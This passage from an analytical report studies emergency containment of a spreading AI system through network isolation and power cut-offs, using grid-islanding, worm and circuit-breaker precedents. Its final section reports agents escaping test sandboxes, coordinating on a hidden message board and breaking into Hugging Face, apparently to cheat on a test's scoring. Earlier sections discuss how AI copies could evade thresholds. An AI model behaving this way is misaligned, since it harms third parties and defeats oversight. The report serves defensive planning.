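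They propose these processors as a way for countries to check each other's AI development, but the same hardware could presumably support an emergency stop. For example, a chip might run only while its processor kept receiving fresh permission. Withholding permission would then stop the chip wherever it was, even if the site had plenty of generator fuel. This would not stop chips without the processor, and a fault or a stolen signing key could shut down legitimate services or keep a dangerous one running.

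Scher and Thiergart consider a less drastic measure particularly promising. Operators could keep the fast links within a group of, say, 128 chips but limit the group's outside connection to a speed that is fast enough for text and far too slow for training. That would interrupt training across several sites, but it would not stop the system from serving users or its agents from coordinating.

Cutting power is harder when AI chips share a building with other services. Staff can often recognise racks of AI chips because they draw much more power than ordinary ones, but these racks may share a UPS and cooling with other tenants. A UPS of 2 to 5 megawatts could supply roughly 140 to 360 eight-chip servers of 14 kilowatts each, or a mixture of AI servers, hospital records and payment systems. Switching off the UPS would stop everything it supplies. Switching off one rack does less harm, but staff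 have to know which one. In case 2, where copies run on traceable rented machines, the provider's records should identify the rack.

Even cutting power to the right AI racks may not be enough. An agent's program running on an ordinary server elsewhere in the building could still call a model in another region unless somebody had also cut that server's network connection.

Switching a server off clears its working memory but doesn't erase its disks, so weights stored on a disk can run again once the power returns. If the disk holds only encrypted weights, however, cutting the power makes destroying the encryption keys much more effective, because even a server that had already loaded the weights would need the key again. But investigators lose any evidence that existed only in memory.

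### What a sudden loss of demand does to the grid

Generators have to match demand from moment to moment. When a large load disappears, they briefly produce too much and the grid's frequency rises. The voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines.

During the July 2026 event, demand across PJM's territory fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts in about a minute. Grid frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.092. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, while operators and automatic equipment lowered the voltage. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability.

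During the event, a first group of data centres, drawing about 2,970 megawatts, switched from the grid to backup power. This raised the grid's voltage, which caused a second group, drawing 1,099 megawatts, to switch too. An authority that abruptly disconnected several large sites might therefore push neighbouring sites off the grid. The neighbouring sites' computers would probably keep running, but the additional loss of demand would make the grid harder to control.

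A deliberate cut-off could disrupt the grid less than these accidents did if the grid operator knew about it beforehand. Operators could disconnect the sites in stages and reduce power stations' output at the same pace. That would take longer, and the load disconnected could be larger than any PJM has lost. Wharton's presentation gives maximum loads of about 4,248 megawatts for the data centres around Loudoun County and 2,186 for those around Prince William County. The two areas may not peak together, but their combined maximum is about 1.7 times what PJM lost in July 2026.

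New federal rules may make planning easier. In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit its first reliability standards for data centres and similar loads by the end of the year. NERC's draft rules would register the owners and operators of sites that draw at least 50 megawatts from high-voltage lines. The rules are meant to protect the grid, but an authority could also use the register to find whom to contact at the largest sites. A small site with only a few AI servers would not appear in it.

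### Power cut-off compared with isolation

How a power cut-off compares with isolation depends on whether it includes the backup supplies.

| Aim | Isolation | Cutting only the grid supply | Cutting all supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the system's operation | Copies inside keep running | No effect until backup supplies run out | Copies inside stop while the power is off |
| Stop its spread | Copies can't leave the region but can spread within it | No effect until backup supplies run out | Copies inside can't spread |
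| Stop its coordination | Copies can't coordinate across the boundary but can within it | No effect until backup supplies run out | Copies inside can't coordinate |
| Stop its effects on the world | Copies can still affect anything they reach inside the region | No effect until backup supplies run out | Copies inside can't start new actions |

A complete power cut-off does better on all four aims inside the region and is also more tolerant of mistakes. One missed network link can keep agents in contact, whereas cutting power to 99 of 100 equally large data centres stops 99% of their computing. A surviving copy could still do harm or spread from the last site.

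The main disadvantage is that people have to do work inside the buildings. In case 1, where the system runs only in known data centres, the developer and its cloud providers have staff who can do it. They would do best to order a remote shutdown first, cut the outside links so that nothing can leave, and then disconnect the racks by hand. In case 2, the owner of a shared building may have to choose between tracing the right racks and disconnecting every tenant.

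In case 3, where copies are on machines nobody has listed, a regional blackout would, unlike the more precise measures, stop most desktop computers and small servers without anyone having to find them. But laptops would run for hours on battery, and computers in buildings with solar panels or generators might run much longer. Everyone else in the region would also lose power.

*There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* argues that controls on electricity are worth having, even though off-grid generation and distributed computing weaken them, because they may fail for different reasons from other controls. This is partly true of power cut-off and isolation. Cutting the power can stop a server even if responders missed one of its network cables, and isolation can still work when a site has diesel generators. But an uncooperative site operator could keep both the generators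 and the private links working, so responders who use both measures still need a way to get into the building.

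## What does the islanding of electricity grids teach?

Electricity grids are the closest existing example of a huge network that automatic equipment cuts apart in an emergency. Engineers call this islanding. The grid splits into parts, or islands, that each have to keep running on their own. Official investigators have studied two recent European cases in detail. In January 2021 the continental grid split in two, and operators rejoined the parts about an hour later. In April 2025 the grid of Spain and Portugal separated from France's but still collapsed.

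### How a grid splits and rejoins

Large generators across continental Europe, from Portugal to Turkey, turn in step. Their alternating current completes 50 cycles a second, so the grid's frequency is 50 hertz everywhere. The lines between the generators help to keep them in step. A generator that gets slightly ahead sends out more power, and the extra load slows it down again.

An emergency split usually happens as follows:

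1. A line or other piece of equipment fails, or switches off because it is carrying too much power. That power shifts to neighbouring lines.
2. The remaining lines become too weak to hold two groups of generators together. One group runs ahead of the other, and power surges back and forth between them.
3. Protective relays, which are automatic devices that measure conditions on each line, detect the overload or the surges and open the lines. Operators can also open lines themselves, but a split may be over before they have time to act.
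4. Each island now has only its own generators and customers. Its frequency falls if it has too little power and rises if it has too much. Generators automatically adjust their output in response.
5. If the frequency keeps falling, other relays disconnect blocks of customers at preset levels. This load shedding cuts off some customers to save the supply of the rest.
6. Once both islands are stable, operators adjust them until the frequency, the voltage and the timing of the cycles nearly match on both sides of an open switch. They then close the switch, which resynchronises the islands.

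### How fast the frequency falls

An island with too little power may have only seconds before it fails. Energy stored in its heavy spinning generators covers the shortfall at first, but the generators slow down as they release it. Engineers measure this stored energy with the inertia constant, H. *The Inertia Challenge in Europe* (2021), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, defines H as the energy in the rotating machines divided by the capacity of all the generators online. If H is 5 seconds, the machines hold as much energy as all the generators would produce in 5 seconds at full output.

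Just after a split, before generators or relays have responded, the frequency changes at this rate:

rate of change = −(power deficit ÷ generating capacity) × normal frequency ÷ (2 × H)

The 2 is there because rotational energy depends on the square of speed, so a machine that slows by 1% gives up about 2% of its energy. For a deficit of 10%, an inertia constant of 5 seconds and a normal frequency of 50 hertz, the rate is

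−0.10 × 50 ÷ (2 × 5) = −0.5 hertz per second

At that rate, an island's frequency would fall to 49 hertz in two seconds, where Spain begins to disconnect ordinary customers. After five seconds it would be at 47.5 hertz, the lowest frequency Spanish generators have to tolerate. Doubling the deficit or halving the inertia would halve these times.

Reserve generation slows the fall in frequency, but it takes time to arrive. The fastest ordinary reserves take two seconds to start and up to 30 to deploy fully, according to FAU (2025), a German university that analysed the Iberian blackout. Load shedding therefore has to be automatic. ENTSO-E expects inertia to decline steadily between 2025 and 2040, so Europe's grids will probably have less time to respond.

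### Choosing where to cut

Relays open lines wherever a disturbance reaches them, so the islands they create may be badly out of balance. Researchers have looked for ways to compute a better division and open lines deliberately, which they call controlled islanding. *Multi-Layer Spectral Clustering Approach to Intentional Islanding In Bulk Power Systems* (2019) describes it as a last resort for preventing cascading outages.

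The researchers treat the grid as a graph, with substations as nodes and the lines between them as edges, and an algorithm chooses which edges to remove. *A Hybrid Submodular Optimization Approach to Controlled Islanding with Post-Disturbance Stability Guarantees* (2023) sets several conditions for a good choice. Generators that swing together (coherent generators) should stay in the same island, since they are likely to remain in step. Each island should be able to match supply and demand, if necessary by shedding load, without overloading its remaining lines. Each should also contain at least one generator that can start without outside power, so that operators can restart the island if it fails.

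Among the cuts that meet such conditions, the algorithm looks for the least harmful one, and there are different ways to measure harm. Suppose one cut opens a single line carrying 200 megawatts east, and another opens two lines, one carrying 300 megawatts east and the other 280 megawatts west. The single-line cut interrupts less power, 200 megawatts against 580, but it leaves one island 200 megawatts short and the other with 200 too many. The two-line cut leaves an imbalance of only 20 megawatts. *Controlled Islanding via Weak Submodularity* (2018) minimises the imbalance, because the imbalance approximates how many customers will lose power. *Constraint Clustering Based Islanding Scheme For Power Networks* (Davarikia and Znidi, 2020) minimises the interrupted flow.

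Checking every possible cut would take far too long. Even 39 nodes can be divided into two groups in about 275 billion ways, although many of these would leave an island in disconnected pieces. Davarikia and Znidi use a faster method called spectral clustering. It makes a table of the power flows between each pair of nodes, uses the table to place nodes with large flows between them close together, and then groups nearby nodes into islands. Before placing the nodes, they adjust the table to keep coherent generators together and to protect lines that must stay closed.

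They tested the method on a simulated grid with 39 nodes, which is much weaker evidence than use in a real emergency. Engineers who work with real grids are more cautious. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from the American electricity research institute EPRI, calls deliberately islanding an area with dangerously high voltage "a very risky strategy" that is also hard to design. EPRI adds that the industry increasingly keeps grids connected unless separation is unavoidable, because connected grids can help each other. The relays that disconnect the lines between grids as a last resort have a much better record.

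### The European split of 8 January 2021

The split began at Ernestinovo, a substation in Croatia. According to ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021), demand was low in the Balkans because the weather was warm and people had just celebrated Orthodox Christmas, while central and western Europe were cold. As a result, about 5,800 megawatts were flowing north-west across what became the line of separation.

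Much of this power passed through a single coupler, which joined two sections of the Ernestinovo substation. Alarms about the coupler had sounded repeatedly since noon. Croatian operators judged the situation stable because their forecasts didn't show the flow rising further. But the flow rose after 14:00, and the operators were still discussing what to do when the coupler switched itself off at 14:04:25. Transformers at the substation overloaded next, followed by a line in Serbia. The two halves of the grid then fell out of step, and within 20 seconds relays had disconnected every line between them, from the Romanian–Ukrainian border to the Adriatic.

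| | North-west | South-east |
|---|---|---|
| Imbalance after the split | 5,800 megawatts too little | 5,800 megawatts too much |
| Initial change in frequency | Fell by 0.06 hertz per second | Rose by 0.3 hertz per second |
| Most extreme frequency | 49.74 hertz | 50.6 hertz |
| Main automatic responses | Generators raised output; France and Italy disconnected about 1,700 megawatts of industrial demand; up to 595 megawatts came from the Nordic countries and Great Britain | Generators lowered output; Turkey disconnected 975 megawatts of generation |

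The imbalance was the same size on both sides, but the frequency changed five times as fast in the south-east. The formula implies that the north-west had about five times as much energy in its rotating machines. This gave it more time to respond, and its frequency took about 15 seconds to reach its lowest point, according to *System separation in the Continental Europe Synchronous Area on 8 January 2021* (2021), a bulletin from PSE, the Polish grid operator.

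The frequency never came near 49 hertz, so ordinary customers kept their power. The French and Italian factories that lost power had agreed to this by contract. But about 5,200 megawatts of generation disconnected during the split, in some cases violating the rules for staying connected.

People then took over from the automatic equipment. The German operator Amprion coordinated the return to 50 hertz in the north-west. In the south-east, EU rules gave this role to Romania's operator, the largest there, but it was busy with a major disturbance in its own grid. Serbia's operator took the role because it could communicate with nearly all the others. Croatia's operator led the resynchronisation, starting with the Ernestinovo coupler, which had a device that checks whether both sides match before the coupler closes. The two areas were reconnected at 15:08.

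ENTSO-E concluded that operators handled the event better than a similar split in 2006, partly because they had since introduced binding rules and a shared warning system. But operators still had no resynchronisation procedure for the whole continental grid, and ENTSO-E recommended creating one.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The Iberian collapse started with high voltage, which separation and load shedding are poorly suited to fixing. Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Long lines that carry little ordinary power produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators can absorb it and bring the voltage down. But when the voltage gets too high, a generator disconnects to protect itself and stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and other generators disconnect too.

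ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) traces this chain to a combination of failures. Many wind and solar plants did not adjust their reactive power in response to voltage, and some conventional generators absorbed less reactive power than expected under the rules. Spain also had shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but staff had to switch them on by hand. At 12:32, 42% of the reactors' capacity was disconnected, and staff had no time to connect it.

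The table combines ENTSO-E's figures for the first losses with the Spanish government's timings for the rest.

| Time on 28 April | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 to 12:33:17 | A further 1,655 megawatts disconnect in south-western and central Spain |
| 12:33:19.6 | The Iberian grid falls out of step with France's |
| 12:33:20.5 | Morocco separates |
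| 12:33:20.6 | Frequency falls below 49 hertz, the first level for disconnecting ordinary customers |
| 12:33:21.5 | The last alternating-current line to France opens, at 48.46 hertz |
| 12:33:22.0 | Frequency falls below 48 hertz, the last load-shedding level |
| 12:33:24.0 | A direct-current link to France stops |
| 12:33:29.7 | No voltage remains in mainland Spain |

ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) records that Spain had lost about 2,500 megawatts of generation, including smaller losses, by 12:33:18. The frequency later fell from 49.5 to 48 hertz in less than two seconds, considerably faster than in the worked example. Load shedding began with the pumps that refill hydroelectric reservoirs, which were drawing 2,037 megawatts, and moved on to ordinary customers, but it slowed the fall only briefly. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines,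 which raises the voltage. EPRI warns that load shedding can accelerate the collapse in a grid with this kind of voltage problem.

Separation from France didn't help either, because the cause was inside the peninsula and generators there kept disconnecting. France had been supplying up to 3,807 megawatts, but that support was already unreliable. Once the two grids were out of step, the flow reversed, and within a second Spain was sending 5,587 megawatts to France. The direct-current link made matters slightly worse. This kind of link doesn't require the grids to be in step, so it kept running after the other lines had disconnected and carried about 1,000 megawatts out of the failing grid for more than two seconds.

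Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that inertia on the day of the blackout was above the level ENTSO-E recommends, which is evidence against low inertia as the cause. The operator has an interest in how people explain the blackout, but ENTSO-E's panel also blamed voltage.

Separation doesn't always fail in this way. Iberia had also split from the rest of Europe for about an hour on 24 July 2021. *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022), published by ACER, the EU's energy regulator, found no major damage to the power system, although some customers lost supply. Even in 2025, nobody in Spain's Balearic Islands was cut off. The islands lost 96.5 megawatts when their link to the mainland failed, but local generators made up the difference.

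The separation also protected the grid on the other side. More than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, but ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* found no significant disturbance in the rest of Europe, apart from brief disruption in a small area of south-western France.

To restore the supply, Spanish operators deliberately created new islands. They started some with power from France and Morocco and others with hydroelectric plants that could start without outside power. They gradually added generators and customers to each island, then joined the islands once they were large and stable enough. The first power from France arrived at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse. The southern island lost its Moroccan supply and had to start again at 14:34. Operators joined the first two large islands at 17:49, about half of Spain's demand had power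 by 22:30, and 99.95% had it by 7:00 the next morning.

### How an isolated computing region differs

Grid engineers split a network to keep as many islands as possible running, whereas responders would isolate a region to confine or stop something inside it. The Iberian separation failed by the engineers' standard because the whole peninsula lost power, but it succeeded as containment because the disturbance hardly spread beyond the boundary. It is therefore more encouraging for AI isolation than it first appears, as long as no copies of the AI system are already outside the isolated region.

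But an electrical island that can't balance supply and demand collapses by itself. The Iberian grid collapsed eight seconds after its last alternating-current line to France disconnected. A data centre without network links has no comparable balance to maintain, so its machines keep computing, on backup power if necessary, until someone stops them.

A partial cut in a power grid also tends to become a complete one. When most of the lines between two areas have disconnected, the remaining ones have to carry all the power, so they overload and disconnect too. That is why the 2021 split took only 20 seconds and nobody had to coordinate it. A congested data link only slows down, so responders who leave one connected can't rely on overload to cut it. The direct-current link to France is a better comparison for a data link, because it stayed in service until the voltage supplying it collapsed.

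The most important difference is that a grid fault doesn't adapt to the response or copy itself, so it can't spread past the relays that isolate it or lie dormant in another region. Engineers can also use well-understood physics to simulate grid failures, as ENTSO-E's investigators did to reproduce the 2021 separation. Nobody has a comparable model of how a capable AI system would respond to isolation. The grid comparison is therefore much stronger for the accidental incidents that Gruetzemacher describes than for a system that resists containment.

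### What still applies

Planners can still work out the cuts in advance, and the calculation may be easier than for a grid because the isolated region doesn't need to balance supply and demand. They could weight each link by how much legitimate traffic it carries and how hard it is to close, then find the set of links with the lowest total weight that separates every suspected site from the sites they want to protect. This is a standard minimum-cut problem, which computers can solve quickly even for networks with thousands of nodes.

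Getting an accurate map is harder. Croatia's operator had a detailed model of its own grid, but the model it sent to the regional security centre showed the two sections at Ernestinovo as a single node. This left out the coupler between them, whose failure started the split, so the centre's automatic checks couldn't detect the danger. A map of computing links could have similar gaps, particularly for private lines.

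The grid methods apply directly to cutting off a region's power. If an authority blacked out a region that normally exports 5,800 megawatts, the neighbouring grid would face the same shortfall as north-western Europe did in 2021. Grid operators would have to choose a boundary with less power flowing across it, or prepare reserves and disconnect the region in stages. They could ignore most of the conditions that help an island survive, because the aim is to shut the region down, but they would still have to keep the neighbouring grid stable.

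The case for automatic triggers is strong in grids. Spain's grid operators ran out of time to switch on shunt reactors by hand. EPRI reports that during a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022, automatic equipment switched 35 devices that control reactive power and helped prevent a collapse. Automatic triggers work in grids because frequency and voltage are reliable signs of trouble that any relay can measure locally. No single measurement reveals a loss of control over an AI system. Unusually large outgoing transfers could trigger an automatic cut, but a capable system might stay below the threshold, or exceed it deliberately to cause a needless shutdown.

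Gruetzemacher therefore recommends responding to accidents with automatic circuit breakers that people can reset quickly, and to an adversarial system with deliberate, authorised escalation. Automatic measures could still gain time at the start of either kind of incident, when people may not yet know which kind it is.

Planners also have to check how automatic devices interact. Each Spanish generator that disconnected did so to protect its own equipment, but together the disconnections made the power supply collapse. ENTSO-E found that many of the generators' protection settings broke the rules or didn't suit the grid's needs. Cloud software could cause a similar conflict if it treated an isolated region as an ordinary outage and started replacement copies of the AI system elsewhere. Operators would need to switch off this automatic replacement before isolating the region.

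Clear local authority matters just as much when the threat can adapt, because delay gives it more time. In 2021 operators quickly agreed on a substitute when the designated leader in the south-east was unavailable. A plan for AI isolation should name substitutes beforehand, since the designated leader may be unreachable or the AI system may have compromised that leader's communications.

The Iberian evidence on authority is suggestive but less certain. EPRI listened to recordings from the morning of the blackout in which grid operators said that the south was short of generators that could control voltage. They also said that the market's preference for the cheapest generators was an obstacle to getting more. The recordings don't establish whether the operators thought they could override that preference. The electricity companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's review, and Endesa supplied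 the recordings. Both companies own power stations in Spain, so they have a stake in how much blame falls on the grid operator. Still, it is sensible to give the staff who would cut a region's links written instructions on when they may put safety ahead of their commercial obligations.

Grid investigations support drills mainly through their recommendations. After the 2021 split, ENTSO-E called for operators to train for this kind of instability and for a predefined response to each level of alarm. Its report on the Iberian blackout recommends work on testing generators that can start without outside power. EPRI observes that Europe, unlike some other critical industries, has no common requirement for grid operators to train on simulators or earn a certificate. None of these sources measures how much drills improve performance. But even if the threat adapts, a drill can reveal practical problems,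 such as an unknown link or an out-of-date telephone number.

Operators can also reconnect computing regions in stages, as Spain's operators did with its electricity grid. They restored small areas first, checked that each was stable and joined them one at a time, so the failure in the south set back one island instead of the whole country. It would be harder to decide when a computing region was ready, because no instrument can currently establish that a region contains no dormant copy of an AI system, whereas the device at Ernestinovo needed only a few electrical measurements to establish that it was safe to close the coupler.

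## How fast would a disconnection have to be, and how fast have past ones been?

How fast a disconnection has to be depends mainly on how quickly the AI system can copy itself. A six-hour delay leaves 64 times as many copies if the number doubles every hour, but only about a fifth more if it doubles every day. Past emergency stops have taken from seconds, for automatic halts in share trading, to days, for the AI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

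### Where the time goes

The delay runs from the moment the system starts to spread until responders cut the last link or power supply. The table divides an invented six-hour delay into five stages.

| Stage | What has to happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A person or a monitoring program notices that something is wrong | 2 hours |
| Location | Investigators work out which sites or machines the system is using | 1 hour |
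| Decision | Somebody with the authority decides to cut the region off | 2 hours |
| Transmission | The order reaches everyone who controls a link or a power supply, and they check that it is genuine | 30 minutes |
| Execution | Staff carry out the order | 30 minutes |

Execution can be very fast. Most of Egypt's internet routes disappeared almost at once in 2011, and a single command disconnected all of Facebook's data centres in 2021. But even instant execution would save only half an hour here, while halving the decision time would save a full hour. Preparation can shorten every stage after detection. For example, an inventory of copies speeds up location, and a tested contact list speeds up transmission. Detection is harder to plan for, because nobody knows how long a system has gone unnoticed until it is detected.

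Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for such delays inside a typical AI company, using methods that engineers developed for industries such as aviation. One failure they identify is that the order to stop a running AI system comes too late. Staff may recognise the danger promptly but lose time getting approval, or a warning from elsewhere in the company may come late or not at all to the person who could act on it.

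An analysis of companies' public documents found that the documents give someone the authority to expand the use of a model but don't name anyone with matching authority to restrict it. Companies may have settled this internally. If they haven't, the decision stage will include an argument about who is allowed to decide.

### How the number of copies grows

If every copy takes the same time to produce another, the number at the moment of the cut is

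copies at the cut = starting copies × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

up to the number that the available hardware can run. For a six-hour delay, a doubling time of one hour gives 2^6, or 64 times the starting number. A doubling time of one day gives 2^(6/24), or about 1.2 times. The table starts with ten copies.

| Delay | Doubling every hour | Doubling every day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 20 | 10 |
| 6 hours | 640 | 12 |
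| 12 hours | 40,960 | 14 |
| 24 hours | 168 million, far more than the hardware could run | 20 |

The number of servers that the system can rent or take over limits how many copies it can run. The world's AI chips are equivalent to roughly 850,000 eight-chip servers, but most are busy with their owners' work. If the system can get 200 servers, starts with ten copies and doubles every hour, it reaches the limit in about 4 hours and 20 minutes. Delaying the disconnection beyond that point adds no running copies, though the existing ones can keep acting and can store more weights on ordinary disks.

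The formula can also give the longest delay that responders can allow. Suppose they could search at most 100 servers. Going from 10 copies to 100 takes about 3.3 doublings, so they would have 3 hours and 20 minutes if the number of copies doubled hourly and more than three days if it doubled daily.

Nobody knows what the doubling time would be. The replication experiments described earlier measured how often a model succeeded on test machines, not how fast copies would multiply on real networks. A doubling time of an hour seems too short for a large model on an ordinary connection, because sending a terabyte at 1 gigabit per second takes over two hours, but it is more plausible for a small model or a very fast link. A system could also make no copies for weeks and then many at once, in which case the delay after the first visible copy would matter less than what happened before that copy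 appeared.

### What it would have taken to stop a computer worm

Computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another without human help, present a similar race between spread and response. In July 2001 the Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours. *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) used simulations to work out how quickly and how widely defenders would have had to block it.

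Each infected computer in the simulation tried ten random internet addresses per second. There are about 4.3 billion addresses, so with 360,000 vulnerable computers roughly one try in 12,000 succeeded, and an infected computer needed about 20 minutes on average to find its first victim. The model for the spread is

rate of change of i = β × i × (1 − i)

Here i is the share of vulnerable computers that are infected, and β is the rate at which one infected computer reaches vulnerable ones. While i is small, infections grow exponentially, doubling about every 14 minutes at these settings. Growth slows as i approaches 1 because few computers are left to infect, much as a shortage of hardware would slow an AI system.

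The researchers compared two defences. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from each computer identified as infected. Content filtering blocks any data that matches the worm's code, so the worm needs to be identified only once. The results below assume an ideal case in which every network takes part and all are notified of an infection at the same time. To allow for unlucky outbreaks, the researchers required a defence to succeed in 95% of simulations.

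| Speed of the worm | Aim after 24 hours | Time to react with blacklisting | Time to react with content filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tries per second (Code-Red) | At most 1% infected | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 100 tries per second | At most 10% infected | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |

The 20-minute limit for blacklisting matches the time an infected computer needs to find a victim. If defenders block each infected computer sooner than that, it infects fewer than one other computer on average and the outbreak dies out. For a worm making 1,000 tries per second, even content filtering had to start within two minutes.

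Moore and colleagues then used a map of the real internet, with 11,582 networks, and assumed that only some of them filtered traffic. They kept Code-Red's original speed and a two-hour reaction time. When 75% of networks filtered their own customers' traffic, the worm still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable computers. When only the 40 best-connected providers filtered traffic, the worm infected less than 5%, because those providers also carry traffic between other networks.

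Reacting faster couldn't make up for missed paths. Filtering at the 100 best-connected providers covered 99.7% of the paths between networks, but a worm making 100 infection attempts per second infected at least 18% of vulnerable computers even when filtering began in less than a second. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences would have to start automatically within minutes and cover nearly every path.

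An AI system would probably spread more slowly than Code-Red, a tiny program that could run on an ordinary web server. Copying a large model requires transferring a huge file and finding scarce chips to run it on, so the deadlines for containing Code-Red are probably too strict for an AI system. The result about missed paths is more relevant, because a fast-growing system needs only a few open paths.

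Content filtering may be less useful against an AI system than against a worm. Moore and colleagues point out that if a worm kept changing its code, content filtering could become no better than blacklisting. An AI agent can write a different program or message each time, so defenders may have no fixed pattern to block. Full isolation avoids this problem by blocking all traffic, including harmless traffic.

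### Disconnection during the Morris worm

Disconnecting can also slow the response, as the first major worm outbreak on the internet showed. On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a worm that spread much faster than he had intended. It infected several thousand computers and overloaded many of them. Many sites disconnected to protect themselves, and the US military separated its network from the main research network for about a day.

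Within about twelve hours, programmers at several universities had worked out how to slow the worm. They sent out repairs over the same network, so disconnected sites couldn't receive them or report their own findings. Some of these sites normally relayed email for others, so their disconnection delayed messages elsewhere. A friend of Morris's sent an anonymous message during the first night explaining how to stop the worm, but it arrived too late to help most people. Jon Rochlis and Mark Eichin, who analysed the worm at MIT, later argued that sites that disconnected at the first sign of trouble had hurt themselves and the wider community.

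Administrators eventually removed every copy of the 1988 worm, according to a contributor to *Santa Fe city government computers knocked out by worm*, a discussion among network operators. The contributor adds that most later worms, including Code-Red, were still around when they wrote. Complete removal was much easier in 1988 because the internet was tiny.

Before isolating a region today, responders would need to put repair tools and instructions inside it and set up a way to communicate that doesn't use the links they are about to cut. This would delay the disconnection unless someone had already done it.

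### Stopping air traffic and share trading

On 11 September 2001 the United States cleared its entire airspace of civilian flights for the first time. Air traffic controllers in Boston realised at about 8:25 a.m. that hijackers had taken over an aircraft. Hijacked aircraft hit the World Trade Center at 8:46 and 9:03. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped take-offs nationwide at about 9:25. At about 9:42, after a third aircraft had hit the Pentagon, the manager in charge of the FAA's national command centre, who was on his first day in the post, ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport.

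About 4,500 aircraft were in the air, and the airspace was clear by about 12:15 p.m. The full order came about 77 minutes after the first clear warning, and carrying it out took another two and a half hours. The order was unprecedented, but the means of carrying it out already existed. Controllers knew where nearly all the aircraft were and could speak to the pilots, who wanted to land. Canada also accepted more than 200 diverted flights at very short notice.

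An AI system in known data centres (case 1) is most like the aircraft, since the developer can list the sites and contact their operators. Copies on unlisted machines (case 3) would be like aircraft that didn't appear on radar and had no pilot to call. Unlike aircraft, an AI system could also copy itself while officials decide what to do.

Stock exchanges can stop much faster because they have agreed on the trigger in advance, so no official has to decide whether the situation is serious enough. American exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rule, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. It stops again at 13%, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. On 9 March 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19, the market opened at 9:30 a.m., the index reached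 the 7% limit at 9:34, and trading resumed at 9:49.

A badly chosen trigger can make matters worse. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016, with a pause at 5% and closure for the day at 7%. The limits were so close that traders seem to have rushed to sell before the market shut. The rule closed the market on two of its first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators then suspended the rule. Exchanges at least have a precise and undisputed number to use as a trigger, and a mistaken 15-minute pause does limited harm.

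### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face

The most direct evidence about stopping AI agents comes from an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to see their full ability. The main model was an internal one it didn't plan to release. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer meant to have no access to the internet or to other agents.

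The isolation failed because the sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and this service could reach the internet. Agents found flaws that let them send their own requests through the service, and they also left messages for one another there. If the sandboxes are treated as a region, the service was a link missing from OpenAI's cut set.

| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | Event |
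|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to a test run, but on-call staff advise that it doesn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders take the compromised service offline and begin to rebuild it |
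| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems, until Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI reports unusual activity |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face break-in and blocks new runs of the test |
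| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down a remaining version from the same family of models |

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signs should have led to a faster response. The leaders who handled the outage in July did not know how important the message board was, although another team had seen an agent using it in May. Carlucci and colleagues describe this kind of lost warning. On 27 June, responders did receive the warning but underestimated how serious it was. Faster alerts alone wouldn't have corrected that mistake.

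METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how OpenAI's test was scored, so they could cheat on it.

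The agents were active at Hugging Face for about four and a half days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) dates their first action to 02:28 UTC on 9 July and their last to 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. The cut was only one reason the attack faded. Wijk and colleagues found that activity had already dropped sharply before it, and that many agents' runs had ended together early on 12 July for reasons they couldn't establish.

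The investigators had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, a small part of which was missing. Their inquiry covered events only up to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's response, so the timings for 19 July and later come from OpenAI alone.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its investigation was slow at first because commercial AI providers' safety filters blocked staff's requests to analyse the attack, which contained real attack commands. Staff then used an open-weight model on their own machines and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Responders inside an isolated region would also need a local model, because they couldn't reach a commercial one elsewhere.

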